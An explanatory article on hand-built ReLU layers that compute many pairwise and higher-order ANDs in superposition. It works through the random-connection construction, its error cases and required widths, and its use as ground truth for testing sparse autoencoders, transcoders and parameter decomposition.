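# Hand-built networks that compute Boolean functions in superposition, and their use as ground truth for decomposition methods

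## Background: neurons, sparse features and networks with known contents

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, called neurons, and many numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network performs its task well, so nobody chooses any particular weight or knows offhand what it is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out, usually by splitting a network into smaller parts that a person can study one at a time. The field has several methods for splitting networks but no settled way to check the results.

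One possible way to check a decomposition method is to run it on a small network whose contents are known. Instead of training the network, a person writes its weights by hand so that it computes a chosen list of logical functions, then sees whether the method finds them. Trained networks are hard to interpret because they appear to fit many more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, so the hand-built network must do the same for the test to be very useful. Since 2024, theorists have worked out in some detail how to build such networks, but researchers have barely begun to test interpretability methods on them.

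### Neurons, features and directions

A layer receives a list of numbers x. Each neuron in the layer multiplies every entry of x by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. In matrix form, a layer of d neurons computes

a(x) = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W has one row of weights per neuron and b lists the d biases. The number d is the width of the layer, and the d numbers in a(x) are its activations.

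A feature is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. It has the value 1 when active and 0 when inactive, so each feature is one bit. What makes a property a feature of a trained network is an open question. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and leaned towards one without committing to it. The builder of a hand-built network decides what the input bits are, so the question does not arise there. The number of features is m, and the value of feature k on input x is fₖ(x).

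Most properties are absent from most inputs. For example, a text is rarely in French and about both a dog and a legal contract. Sparsity, written s, is the largest number of features that may be active on one input. The theory assumes that s is much smaller than both m and d.

In the model that Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use, every feature has a fixed vector φₖ, its direction, and the activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are active:

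a(x) = Σₖ φₖ fₖ(x).

The readout of feature k is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, rₖ · a(x), used to recover the feature's value. If all the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, reading along a feature's own direction returns its exact value. But a layer of width d has room for only d such directions. When m is larger than d, some directions must overlap, and the features are then in superposition.

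For example, three features can have unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane (d = 2). When only the first feature is active, its readout is 1 and the other two readouts are −1/2. That −1/2 is interference, the part of a readout that comes from features other than the one being read. A ReLU after the readout turns it into 0, so two dimensions carry three features without error when s = 1. When two features are active, each of their readouts drops to 1/2. When all three are active, the vectors cancel, and the layer holds the same zero vector as when nothing is active. No decoder can tell those two cases apart, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out about this arrangement in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

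The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the width. For a fixed s and a fixed tolerance, a width of order log m is therefore enough to store m features.

### One neuron, one AND

For two bits x and y, a single neuron with both input weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1 computes their AND exactly:

ReLU(x + y − 1) = x AND y.

The quantity inside the brackets is −1 when both bits are off and 0 when just one is on, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. It outputs 1 only when both bits are on.

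A gate is a Boolean function of a few features. AND is a good gate to focus on because other gates can be written as linear combinations of the input bits and their AND. For bits x and y, x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y), and exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, equals x + y − 2(x AND y). A linear readout of x, y and x AND y can therefore compute both without extra neurons.

Hänni and colleagues use the term "universal AND" for the task of computing the AND of every pair of m features. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and if no two gates share a neuron, the layer needs that many neurons. That is 4,950 neurons for 100 features and just under 50 million for 10,000. Hänni and colleagues show that a far narrower layer is enough if each neuron is used for many pairs. The unshared layer is also no use for testing interpretability methods, because each neuron computes a single gate and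 a list of the neurons is therefore a full description of what the layer computes.

Once gates share neurons the readouts stop being exact, and a construction needs a rule for how far off they may be. The rule that Hänni and colleagues adopt is ε-linear representation. A layer represents a set of features in this sense if there is one readout vector rₖ per feature such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

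for every feature k and every allowed input x. (The readout may include a constant term.) "Every allowed input" means every input with at most s active features, so the condition limits the worst case. The 2022 toy models minimised an average error, and an average can look good while a few rare inputs go badly wrong. If ε is below 1/2, rounding the readout at 1/2 recovers the bit exactly.

A more common definition requires only separability, which means that some readout is always larger when the feature is active than when it is inactive. This is too weak for building circuits. Suppose a readout is between 0 and 1 when its feature is inactive and between 1.1 and 2 when it is active. A threshold between 1 and 1.1 separates the two cases perfectly. But adding two such readouts doesn't reliably compute the AND of their features, because the sum can be as low as 2.2 when both are active and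 as high as 3 when only one is. Hänni and colleagues prove the stronger result that for some separable features, no layer of ReLU neurons can make their AND even separable.

Features that satisfy the ε rule do not have this problem. When the one-neuron AND takes the readouts of two such features as inputs, its output is off by less than 2ε, because each readout contributes an error below ε and ReLU never enlarges a difference. This bound is twice the bound for a single readout, and it will keep growing through further layers unless something reduces the error.

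### Storing features and computing new ones

Superposition can refer to storage or computation, and the two are easily confused. A layer can store many features in few dimensions so that a readout recovers the original features. It can also use few neurons to compute many new features, such as the AND of input features, which a readout can then recover.

If a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, one for each input bit, any linear readout of them is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, and no such sum equals an AND. Its error must be at least 1/4 on some input. To see this, let e(x, y) be the error on bits x and y, with all other features off, and consider e(0,0) − e(1,0) − e(0,1) + e(1,1). The weighted sum and the constant cancel, while the AND leaves a 1 (up to sign), so the four errors cannot all be smaller than 1/4 in magnitude. The readout x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 reaches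 this limit, with an error of exactly 1/4 in all four cases. Therefore, only a maximum error below 1/4 is evidence of a nonlinear step.

Elhage and colleagues are the origin of the standard small models of storage. They generated artificial inputs in which each of m features was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network squeezed these through d < m dimensions and tried to restore them:

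h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters designated as more important. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it began to represent the others as well, which caused some interference. In larger runs, the extra features first appeared in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Without the final ReLU, the network never represented extra features, however sparse they were. All of these networks were trained to reproduce their input, so they don't compute new features from it.

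In the same work, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned exactly that arrangement. They then trained networks with m = 100 features and only d = 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. When inputs were sparse enough, neurons were each used for several features, and the networks still approximated the absolute values usefully.

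They also traced how one such network did this. In their example, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and passes its activation to output A with weight 1/2 and to output B with weight 2. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, so output B correctly receives 1 and output A receives a stray 1/4. If A is 1, the activation is 2, so output A correctly receives 1 and output B receives a stray 4. Another neuron pushes output B down in that case, and the ReLU on the output removes the negative remainder. The network shares the neuron unevenly because one large error that is easy to cancel adds less to the loss than two moderate ones.

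This is good evidence that training can find shared computation, at least in a model this small. Its drawback as a reference for testing other methods is that the team knew the task but had to work out the mechanism afterwards, and could not firmly explain a few of the weights in the network they traced. Hänni and colleagues criticized the early toy models for involving almost no computation or doing part of it outside superposition. Their own theory uses bits and gates and covers whole circuits.

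Storage needs a width of order log m, as above, but computation can need far more. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a network of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs needs a width of at least roughly the square root of the length of the list. Shi and colleagues caution that this bound applies to a whole family of tasks, and that a single function from the family may need less width.

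### Splitting activations, layers and weights

Depending on the method, a decomposition splits a network's activations or its weights into components, few of which are needed on any one input.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that decomposes the activations a of some layer. It turns them into a much longer list z, then rebuilds them from that list: z = ReLU(Ea + p) and â = Dz + q. It is trained to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping most entries of z at zero, either through a penalty or by keeping only the few largest. Each column of D is a guess at a feature direction, and each entry of z, called a latent, is a guess at how strongly that feature is active. A sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, had 34 million latents, about 12 million of which were in use. The experimenter chooses the length of z, so such figures are not a count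 of the model's features.

A transcoder has much the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to replace a layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes this as imitating the input-output behaviour of part of a network, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs activations. The transcoder has many more neurons than the original layer, with very few active at a time. Using it in place of the layer makes a computation much easier to follow from one layer to the next, since the link between two latents depends mostly on fixed weights. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks that he and others underrated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. A set of directions that makes activations understandable is a valid description of them even if it makes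 the computation awkward to follow, but a replacement layer can be a wrong account of how the original layer computes even when their outputs match.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components, each a candidate mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed treating all the weights as one vector and writing them as a sum of component vectors. As few components as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Newer versions build components from pieces of the form uᵢvᵢᵀ, which are rank-one matrices. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes it, vᵢ determines what information a piece picks up from the layer's input, uᵢ determines what it adds to the output, and a separate function determines on which inputs it matters. A matrix may have more pieces than it has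 rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. They require that any combination of the pieces that do not matter on an input can be removed, wholly or in part, without changing the output much.

The one-neuron AND illustrates how the three methods differ. An ideal sparse autoencoder on the neuron's output would have a latent that is active when both x and y are on, but it would not show how that activation was computed. An ideal transcoder would have a latent with input weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. An ideal parameter decomposition would return the weight row (1, 1) as a component that matters only when both bits are on. When at most one bit is on, the neuron outputs 0 however much those weights are shrunk, so removing the component doesn't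 change the output.

### Sparse activations and sparse mechanisms

All three approaches favor descriptions in which few things are active at once. There is no general reason to expect the description with the fewest active latents to also identify the mechanisms.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders placed before and after a layer may each have few active latents on every input, while each output latent still depends on many input latents. Ordinary autoencoder training does not discourage this. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the connections, measured by how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes.

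The trouble can go further for transcoders, because pressure towards sparsity can produce a mechanism that the network does not have. Olah's example starts from a network that computes absolute values perfectly, with two neurons for each feature and none shared between features. A transcoder trained on this network normally finds those neurons. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder had already learned a new latent that fired on it and produced the whole output for it. This is sparser, because one active latent replaces three. But the original network treats that input like any other, so the new latent reflects the transcoder's training data and not a mechanism in the network. Olah presents this as a preliminary note that deserves low confidence, but the example is simple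 enough to follow by hand and needs only a repeated input and a reward for sparsity.

The difficulty remains when a method decomposes the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition that could be written down for any network. It has a separate component for every training input, chosen so that it alone gives the right output on that input, and one leftover component that makes the sum equal the original weights. Exactly one component matters per input, which is as sparse as possible, but the result is a lookup table that contains no information about how the network works. Their requirement about removing components in any combination is meant to exclude this, since the invented components would disturb one another's outputs when left in. Even so, they say that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that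 they know of no principled measure of how simple a component is.

### Why a trained network cannot supply the answer

Each of these arguments depends on knowing what the network actually does. Olah could call the extra latent false because he had written down the function and knew that it did not treat the repeated input specially. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise relies on a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism to show that one popular type of transcoder can describe a multi-step computation as a single step.

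Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that when an autoencoder splits up a trained language model's activations, there is no way to know whether the resulting features are units that the model computes with or artifacts of the method. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. They check how accurately the components rebuild the activations, how well a description in words predicts when a latent fires, or what happens to the output when they edit a component. These measures are useful but can mislead. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of them.

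Korznikov and colleagues object that networks built for hand-crafted toy tasks do not process natural language, so it is unclear whether findings about them carry over. They instead trained a small language model that lets only a few neurons per layer be active at a time, and used those neurons as the reference. This reference is closer to real text, but it comes out of training, and the researchers still had to establish by experiment what the neurons meant. A network written by hand is further from real text, but its designer can say what every weight is for, including the weights that serve many gates at once, and can therefore mark each component of a decomposition right or wrong.

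## Building one layer that computes every pairwise AND

With one neuron per gate, computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons. A layer that shares its neurons between gates can do it with 10,000, if no more than a few features are active at once and slightly wrong readouts are acceptable. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni posted the construction in January 2024, in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, and Hänni and colleagues stated it as a theorem later that year. In its basic form the inputs arrive one per coordinate, so that entry k of the input vector is simply feature k. (Inputs that arrive as overlapping directions need a much wider layer.)

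### The recipe

Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. The builder proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a probability p. For every neuron i and every feature k, set the weight Wᵢₖ to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, independently of all the other weights.
2. Set every bias to −1.
3. For every pair of features k and l, list the neurons that connect to both. Call this list Γ(k, l).
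4. To read k AND l, take the average activation of the neurons in Γ(k, l). In other words, the readout vector has the entry 1/|Γ(k, l)| for each neuron on the list and 0 for all others.

The builder draws the weights at random once and then keeps them fixed. The record of each neuron's connections determines the readout of every gate.

To see why the average works, take a neuron in Γ(k, l). Before the ReLU, it computes

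(xₖ + xₗ − 1) + N,

where N is the number of other active features that it connects to. The part in brackets is the one-neuron AND, and N is interference. When few features are active and p is small, N is usually 0. The neurons on the list differ in which other features they connect to, so an active feature outside the pair disturbs only a few of them, and the average dilutes the disturbance.

Now take m = 1,000 features, at most s = 3 of them active, with d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05. The expected numbers of connections are simple products:

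- each neuron connects to mp = 50 features;
- each feature connects to dp = 500 neurons;
- each pair of features shares dp² = 25 neurons, which are the readout neurons of its gate.

The layer has 10,000 neurons and computes 499,500 gates, each read out from 25 neurons, so the average neuron is used to read out about 1,250 gates. A neuron's activation alone is therefore very weak evidence about any one gate.

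### Following one input through the layer

Suppose features A, B and C are active and the other 997 are not. Three gates should then be on: A AND B, A AND C, and B AND C.

A neuron fires if it connects to at least two of the three active features. The probability that it connects to exactly two is 3p²(1 − p) = 0.007125, and the probability that it connects to all three is p³ = 0.000125. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, an average of 71.25 therefore output 1 and 1.25 output 2, for a total of 72.5 active neurons.

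All 25 or so readout neurons for A AND B fire, because each connects to both A and B. Most output 1. About one in twenty also connects to C and outputs 2, so the average is 1.05 instead of 1.

There are 3 × 997 = 2,991 gates with one active member, such as A AND X, where X is an inactive feature. The readout neurons for A AND X all connect to A, but A alone only brings them to zero, so a neuron fires only if it also connects to B or C. Each of those two features connects to 5% of these neurons, so the average readout is 0.10 when it should be 0.

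The remaining 496,506 gates have no active input. A readout neuron for X AND Y fires only if it also connects to two of A, B and C. For about five gates in six, no neuron on the list fires, and the readout is exactly 0. For most of the others, a single neuron fires and the readout is around 0.04. The mean readout over all these gates is about 0.007.

On average, then, the readouts for the three gates that should be on are well separated from the others. For a few combinations of gate and input, however, the readout wrongly crosses 1/2.

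### The error in each of the three cases

The same reasoning gives formulas for any s and p. On an input with s active features, N is the number of active features outside the pair that connect to a given readout neuron, and each connects with probability p.

| Active members of the pair | Active features outside the pair | Activation of a readout neuron | Mean readout | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
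| Both | s − 2 | 1 + N | 1 + (s − 2)p | 1.05 |
| One | s − 1 | N | (s − 1)p | 0.10 |
| Neither | s | ReLU(N − 1) | sp − 1 + (1 − p)ˢ | 0.007 |

The last formula follows because ReLU(N − 1) equals N − 1 except when N is 0, where it is 0 instead of −1. Its mean is therefore sp − 1 + (1 − p)ˢ, where sp is the mean of N and (1 − p)ˢ is the probability that N is 0. In the example, this is 0.15 − 1 + 0.857375 = 0.007375. For small p, it is close to s(s − 1)p²/2, the expected number of pairs of active features that both connect to the neuron.

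The largest error comes from near misses, where exactly one member of the pair is active. When neither member is active, the bias sets the neuron's pre-activation to −1, and one stray feature only raises it to 0. It takes two stray features to produce any output, so the error is proportional to p². When one member is active, the pre-activation is already 0, so a single stray feature produces output and the error is proportional to p.

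All of these errors raise the readout above the gate's true value, because stray features can only add to a neuron's input.

Hänni and colleagues derive the same three cases from the sizes of overlapping lists. Γ(k, l) is the set of neurons that connect to both k and l, and Γ(k, l, j) is the subset that also connect to j. In a near miss, the readout equals the sum of |Γ(k, l, j)| over the other active features j, divided by |Γ(k, l)|. The expected sizes are dp³ and dp², so each other active feature contributes p, which again gives (s − 1)p. When both k and l are active, the excess over 1 has the same form, with s − 2 other active features. When neither is active, the error depends on neurons that connect to k, l and at least two active features, so the ratio is dp⁴ to dp², or p². Their proof sketch bounds the errors slightly more loosely, with an extra factor of s, which doesn't affect the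 theorem because s is fixed.

Individual readouts scatter around these means. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, estimates the scatter by treating the readout as an average over dp² independent neurons, so its variance is one neuron's variance divided by dp². For a near miss in the example, one neuron has a variance of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Dividing by 25 gives 0.0038, or a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is more than half the mean error. In general, the near-miss variance is close to (s − 1)/(dp), so a larger p reduces the scatter but moves the mean further from the truth. A larger width reduces the scatter without moving the mean.

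### Choosing the connection probability

The mean errors call for a small p, but p cannot be too small, or some pairs will share no neuron at all and their gates will be impossible to read in this way. *Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned working note that condenses the mathematics, gives the limit. The number of neurons that connect to both members of a pair is roughly Poisson distributed with mean dp², so the list is empty with probability exp(−dp²). There are about m²/2 pairs. For the expected number of empty lists to be small, p must be greater than about

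√(2 log m / d),

with the natural logarithm. In the example this is 0.037, and p = 0.05 clears it. The probability that a given pair has no readout neuron is then about e⁻²⁵, and the expected number of such pairs among all 499,500 is about seven millionths.

The value of p must also be well below 1/s, because otherwise a typical readout neuron would connect to some stray active feature. Together, the lower and upper limits can rule out every value of p. The working note gives an example with sizes taken from Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model, which has about 4,000 features, 10 to 20 of them active, and about 500 neurons. For these sizes, the lower limit is 0.18, but 1/s is only 0.05 to 0.1. At p = 0.03, only 36% of pairs share even one neuron. A layer of that size therefore can't compute every AND by this method, though it might be able to compute a shorter list.

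The theorem covers the opposite situation, where m is very large and s and ε stay fixed. Hänni and colleagues choose

p = log²m / √d.

With this choice, each pair has an expected dp² = log⁴m readout neurons, whatever the width. By a standard tail bound, the probability that a given pair's list of readout neurons differs from its expected size by more than a fraction 1/log m is at most about 2exp(−log²m / 3). This probability falls faster than any power of m, and there are only about m²/2 lists, so for large m all of them are very likely to be close to their expected size. Similar bounds control the triple and quadruple overlaps. The proof can therefore bound the error of every gate on every allowed input, not just the mean error.

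Meanwhile p shrinks as the layer gets wider, and the errors shrink with it. The near-miss error is of order s log²m / √d, and the error with neither member active is of order s² log⁴m / d. Hänni and colleagues combine the cases into a single bound of log⁴m / √d for fixed s. They conclude that a width of order

d = log⁸m / ε²

is enough to bring every readout within ε. This is polylogarithmic in m, which means that it grows no faster than a fixed power of log m, while the number of gates grows as m². Their near-miss bound would in fact support the smaller width log⁴m / ε², so the eighth power comes from rounding up when they combine the cases. For a theorem about growth rates this hardly matters.

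With m = 1,000 and d = 10,000, the formula for p gives 47.7/100, or about 0.48, so the mean near-miss readout would be 0.95 instead of 0. Reducing p to 0.05 takes a width of about 910,000, which is more neurons than there are gates. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the width. With logarithms to base 2, log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, while one neuron per gate would take 5 × 10¹¹. The shared layer is still smaller by this count, but the count leaves out the factor 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, that factor multiplies the width by 100, which makes the shared layer larger than one with a neuron per gate.

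These figures are only a rough guide because they use 1 for the unstated constant in the theorem. For a particular m and s, it is better to choose p directly from the limits and mean errors, as the example does, than from the asymptotic formula. The zero-or-one weights are also just for convenience, since random Gaussian weights make every AND readable too.

### Gates with more than two inputs

The recipe extends to the AND of n features. The bias becomes 1 − n, so that a neuron fires only when at least n of its features are active. The readout of a gate becomes the average over the neurons that connect to all n of its features. There are dpⁿ of these on average, and because that number falls quickly as n grows, p has to increase.

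In the running example, a triple of features shares only dp³ = 1.25 neurons on average, and about 29% of triples share none. Keeping 25 readout neurons per gate at the same width would require raising p to 0.136.

Near misses are again the main source of error. When n − 1 of the gate's features are active, a readout neuron sits at 0 and passes on every stray, so the mean readout is (s − n + 1)p. To keep this equal to some ε with r readout neurons per gate, the layer needs a width of

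d = r × ((s − n + 1) / ε)ⁿ.

For pairs with s = 3, ε = 0.1 and r = 25, the formula gives 10,000 neurons, as in the example. For triples it gives 25,000, which is small compared with the roughly 166 million triples, partly because with s = 3 a near miss on a triple leaves room for only one stray feature. Halving the near-miss error to 0.05 multiplies the number of neurons by four for pairs, to 40,000, and by eight for triples, to 200,000.

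This disagrees with the published result of Hänni and colleagues, who choose p = log²m / d^(1/n) and state a width of order n/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With that p, the near-miss error is about s log²m / d^(1/n), and bringing it below ε takes a width of order (s log²m / ε)ⁿ. The two widths have the same power of 1/ε for n = 2 but not for larger n. In their proof sketch, they argue only that the interference vanishes as the layer grows. That is true, and the width is still polylogarithmic in m when n, s and ε are fixed. Vaintrob and colleagues were more accurate in their 2024 post, where they warned that denser connections make the interference go to zero more slowly. Averaging over the neurons that connect to all n features does not achieve 1/ε² when n > 2, though a different readout might do better.

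A builder who wants both pairs and triples can give each its own block of neurons, with its own bias and its own p. It is also possible to get triples from the layer with bias −1. A neuron that connects to all three features of a triple outputs 2 when all three are active, 1 when two are, and 0 otherwise, if there is no interference. *Computation in Superposition* combines this with the pair readouts. Write E₁₂ for the average over neurons that connect to features 1 and 2, and so on. Then

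1 AND 2 AND 3 ≈ E₁₂ + E₁₃ + E₂₃ − E₁₂₃.

With all three features active, this is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. With two active, it is 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0, and with fewer than two, every term is 0. Vaintrob and colleagues give the corresponding formula for any fixed number of features.

The shared layer saves a block, but its output sums the errors of several readouts. At p = 0.05 and s = 3, the mean result is 1.15 when all three features in the triple are active. When two of them are active along with one feature outside the triple, the mean is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a separate block with the same p. The layer must still be wide enough for every triple to share neurons, which at p = 0.05 again requires about 200,000 neurons.

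### Other Boolean functions as sums of ANDs

Any Boolean function of n bits is a weighted sum of ANDs of those bits, where a single bit counts as an AND of one bit and a constant as an AND of none. The constant is the function's value when every bit is off. The weight for each single bit is then set to make the sum correct when only that bit is on, then the weight for each pair to make it correct when only those two bits are on, and so on up to all n. Each step leaves the sum unchanged for the earlier inputs, because an AND is 0 unless all its bits are on.

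For example, take the majority function of three bits, which is 1 when at least two are on. The constant and the single bits get weight 0, and each of the three pairs gets weight 1. When all three bits are on, the pairs add up to 3 and the answer should be 1, so the triple gets weight −2:

majority = (1 AND 2) + (1 AND 3) + (2 AND 3) − 2 × (1 AND 2 AND 3).

The layer needs only the neurons that compute the pairs and triples, because the weights go into the readout. One layer can therefore make every function of three features readable, including the majority of every triple.

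In a layer with every bias at −1, an input with only one active feature leaves every neuron at 0, the same as an input with none. No readout of those activations alone can therefore compute functions that depend on single bits, such as OR and exclusive or. A later part of the network may still have access to the original input, as in language models whose layers add their output to a running total. Otherwise the builder can add a block for n = 1, following the same recipe with bias 0. In the example, 500 neurons with p = 0.05 would give each feature about 25 readout neurons. With three features active, the mean readout would be 1.10 for an active feature and 0.15 for an inactive one.

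Exclusive-or can be read out as x + y − 2(x AND y). With error-free values for x and y and the mean AND readouts from the example, this gives about −0.01 when neither bit is active, 0.80 when one is and −0.10 when both are. These results are usable, but their errors are twice those of the AND readouts.

Newgas describes a denser layer in which every neuron has a nonzero weight for every input, so a single active feature changes the activations. With a suitable readout, the same neurons can compute any truth table of two inputs. The method also works for three inputs, but the error grows quickly as that number increases.

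In any of these layers, the weights in the sum set the accuracy that the individual ANDs must have. If each AND is within ε of its true value, the sum is within ε times the total size of the weights, ignoring signs. For majority that total is 5. For the parity of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on, the formula is

x + y + z − 2(xy + xz + yz) + 4xyz,

where a product of bits is their AND. With x, y and z available exactly, the error can reach 6ε from the pairs and 4ε from the triple. Rounding at 1/2 is then safe only if ε is below 1/20. Going by mean near-miss errors alone, that takes slightly more than the 40,000 neurons for pairs and 200,000 for triples worked out above. When the single bits carry an error of ε as well, the total for the parity of n bits is (3ⁿ − 1)/2, which is 13 for three bits and 121 for five.

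Hänni and colleagues use such sums to compute a whole circuit in one layer. In a circuit of two-input gates that is L gates deep, each output depends on at most 2ᴸ inputs, so it can be written as a sum of ANDs of at most 2ᴸ features. They place blocks of neurons side by side, one for each size of AND, and put the weights of the sums into the readouts. The layer's width grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit. Sparsity helps a little, because an AND of more than s features is never on and needs no block. But even with s = 8, a block for ANDs of eight features with p = 0.1 and 25 readout neurons per gate would need 2.5 billion neurons. A single layer is therefore better suited to functions of two or three features than to deep circuits.

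## How wide the layer must be and how much error it can bear

For a million features, the published width of log⁸m / ε² is tens of billions of neurons or more. But a direct calculation for s = 3 shows that about 34,000 neurons are enough to round every gate correctly on every allowed input. To get a usable figure, a builder must decide how large an error is acceptable and whether the layer must be right on every input or only nearly every one.

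### The unluckiest pairs

In the running example (m = 1,000, s = 3, d = 10,000, p = 0.05), a pair of features shares 25 readout neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Because there are 499,500 pairs, a typical draw of the weights leaves about three pairs that share six readout neurons or fewer.

In a near miss with two stray features, the readout is the number of connections from the strays to the gate's readout neurons, divided by the number of those neurons. If a pair has 25 readout neurons, two random strays have 2.5 connections to them on average, and the readout exceeds 1/2 only if they have at least 13. Fewer than one such near miss in a million reaches that number. Even the two worst strays among the other 998 features usually have only 11 or 12 connections.

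For a pair with six readout neurons, three connections are enough to bring the readout to 1/2, and about 2% of near misses do so. The worst inputs produce much larger errors. About 33 of the other 998 features connect to at least two of the six neurons, and any two of them together give a readout of at least 0.67 for a gate that should be at 0.

Pairs that share more neurons than that can also fail. About 11,000 pairs share 15 readout neurons or fewer, and for nearly all of them, some combination of strays pushes the readout above 1/2. The layer in the example therefore breaks the ε rule even at ε = 1/2.

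The layer does much better on random inputs. If the builder rounds at 1/2, about one readout is wrong for every 22 inputs, averaged over draws of the weights and three-feature inputs. Each input has 499,500 readouts, so only about one readout in eleven million is wrong, and an average error rate would make the layer look nearly perfect.

### Calculating a width

Once the weights exist, a builder can find the largest error of each gate without trying every input, because the worst case is always a near miss, where exactly one member of the pair is active. If neither member is active, replacing a stray with a member cannot lower the activation of any of the gate's readout neurons, because the member connects to all of them. If both members are active, there can be one fewer stray than in a near miss, so the error is again no larger. The largest error of k AND l is therefore the sum of the s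 − 1 largest values of |Γ(k, l, j)| over the other features j, divided by |Γ(k, l)|. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million of these triple overlaps, and an ordinary computer can count them.

To choose the width before drawing the weights, the builder can use a standard tail bound (Chernoff's). For one gate and one choice of s − 1 strays, the probability that the near-miss readout reaches ε is at most

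exp(−dp²(1 − g)),

where g is the smallest value of y^(−ε) (1 − p + py)^(s−1) over all y > 1. The number of combinations of a gate and its strays is about m⁴/4 when s = 3. If that number times the bound is at most 1%, a random draw satisfies the ε rule with a probability of at least 99%. The following widths achieve this for s = 3, with p chosen to make the width as small as possible.

| Largest error on any allowed input | p | Neurons for 1,000 features | Neurons for 1,000,000 features |
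|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.11 | 18,000 | 34,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.055 | 150,000 | 280,000 |
| 1/10 | 0.02 | 2.4 million | 4.5 million |
| 0 (one neuron per gate) | – | 499,500 | 5 × 10¹¹ |

The width grows only as log m, so the number of features hardly matters. Some of these widths are below the lower bound that Adler and Shavit prove for families of tasks in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The tolerance matters far more, since halving ε multiplies the width by about eight. This happens because p must fall in proportion to ε and the lists of readout neurons must get longer. For 1,000 features and a maximum error of 1/10, the table's shared layer is almost five times as wide as a layer with one neuron per gate. The bound overstates the risk, so somewhat narrower layers may also work, but there is little reason to expect sharing to save neurons at this size and tolerance.

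The table also suggests that p = 0.05 was a poor choice for a layer whose readouts will be rounded. It kept the mean error low but left each gate with few readout neurons. Raising p to 0.115 at the same width of 10,000 gives each gate about 132. The mean near-miss readout more than doubles, to 0.23, but wrong readouts on random inputs drop from one per 22 inputs to fewer than one per 10,000.

### Evening out the lists and moving the threshold

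A random draw wastes neurons because the shortest lists determine how wide the layer must be. If the layer only has to compute a chosen list of gates, the builder can assign the neurons deliberately. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) gives a scheme for a related task, packing many small networks into one large one. Each neuron of a small network gets its own set of S neurons in the large network. All sets have the same size, two sets from different small networks share at most one neuron, and the sets are spread about evenly over the large network. One small network can then disturb another's readout by at most 1/S of its own signal. To build the sets, Linsefors and Bushnaq space the S neurons at equal steps and choose the step lengths by their prime factors, so that no two sets share more than one neuron.

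The same rules work for gates. If each feature belongs to only one gate, a stray feature connects to at most one of another gate's S readout neurons, so the near-miss error is at most (s − 1)/S. With S = 25 and s = 3, the error is at most 0.08 on every allowed input. A feature that belongs to several gates can connect to several of those neurons, and the guarantee weakens in proportion. The guarantee is useless for universal AND, where every feature belongs to m − 1 gates.

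The limit on overlap also restricts the number of gates. Any two neurons can appear together in only one set, so d neurons allow at most d(d − 1)/(S(S − 1)) sets. For 10,000 neurons and S = 25, this is 166,650. The hand-coded network in *Rotations in Superposition* used S = 6, and a larger S would have forced some sets to share two neurons in a network of that size. With S = 6, a single active circuit could still disturb another by up to a sixth of its signal.

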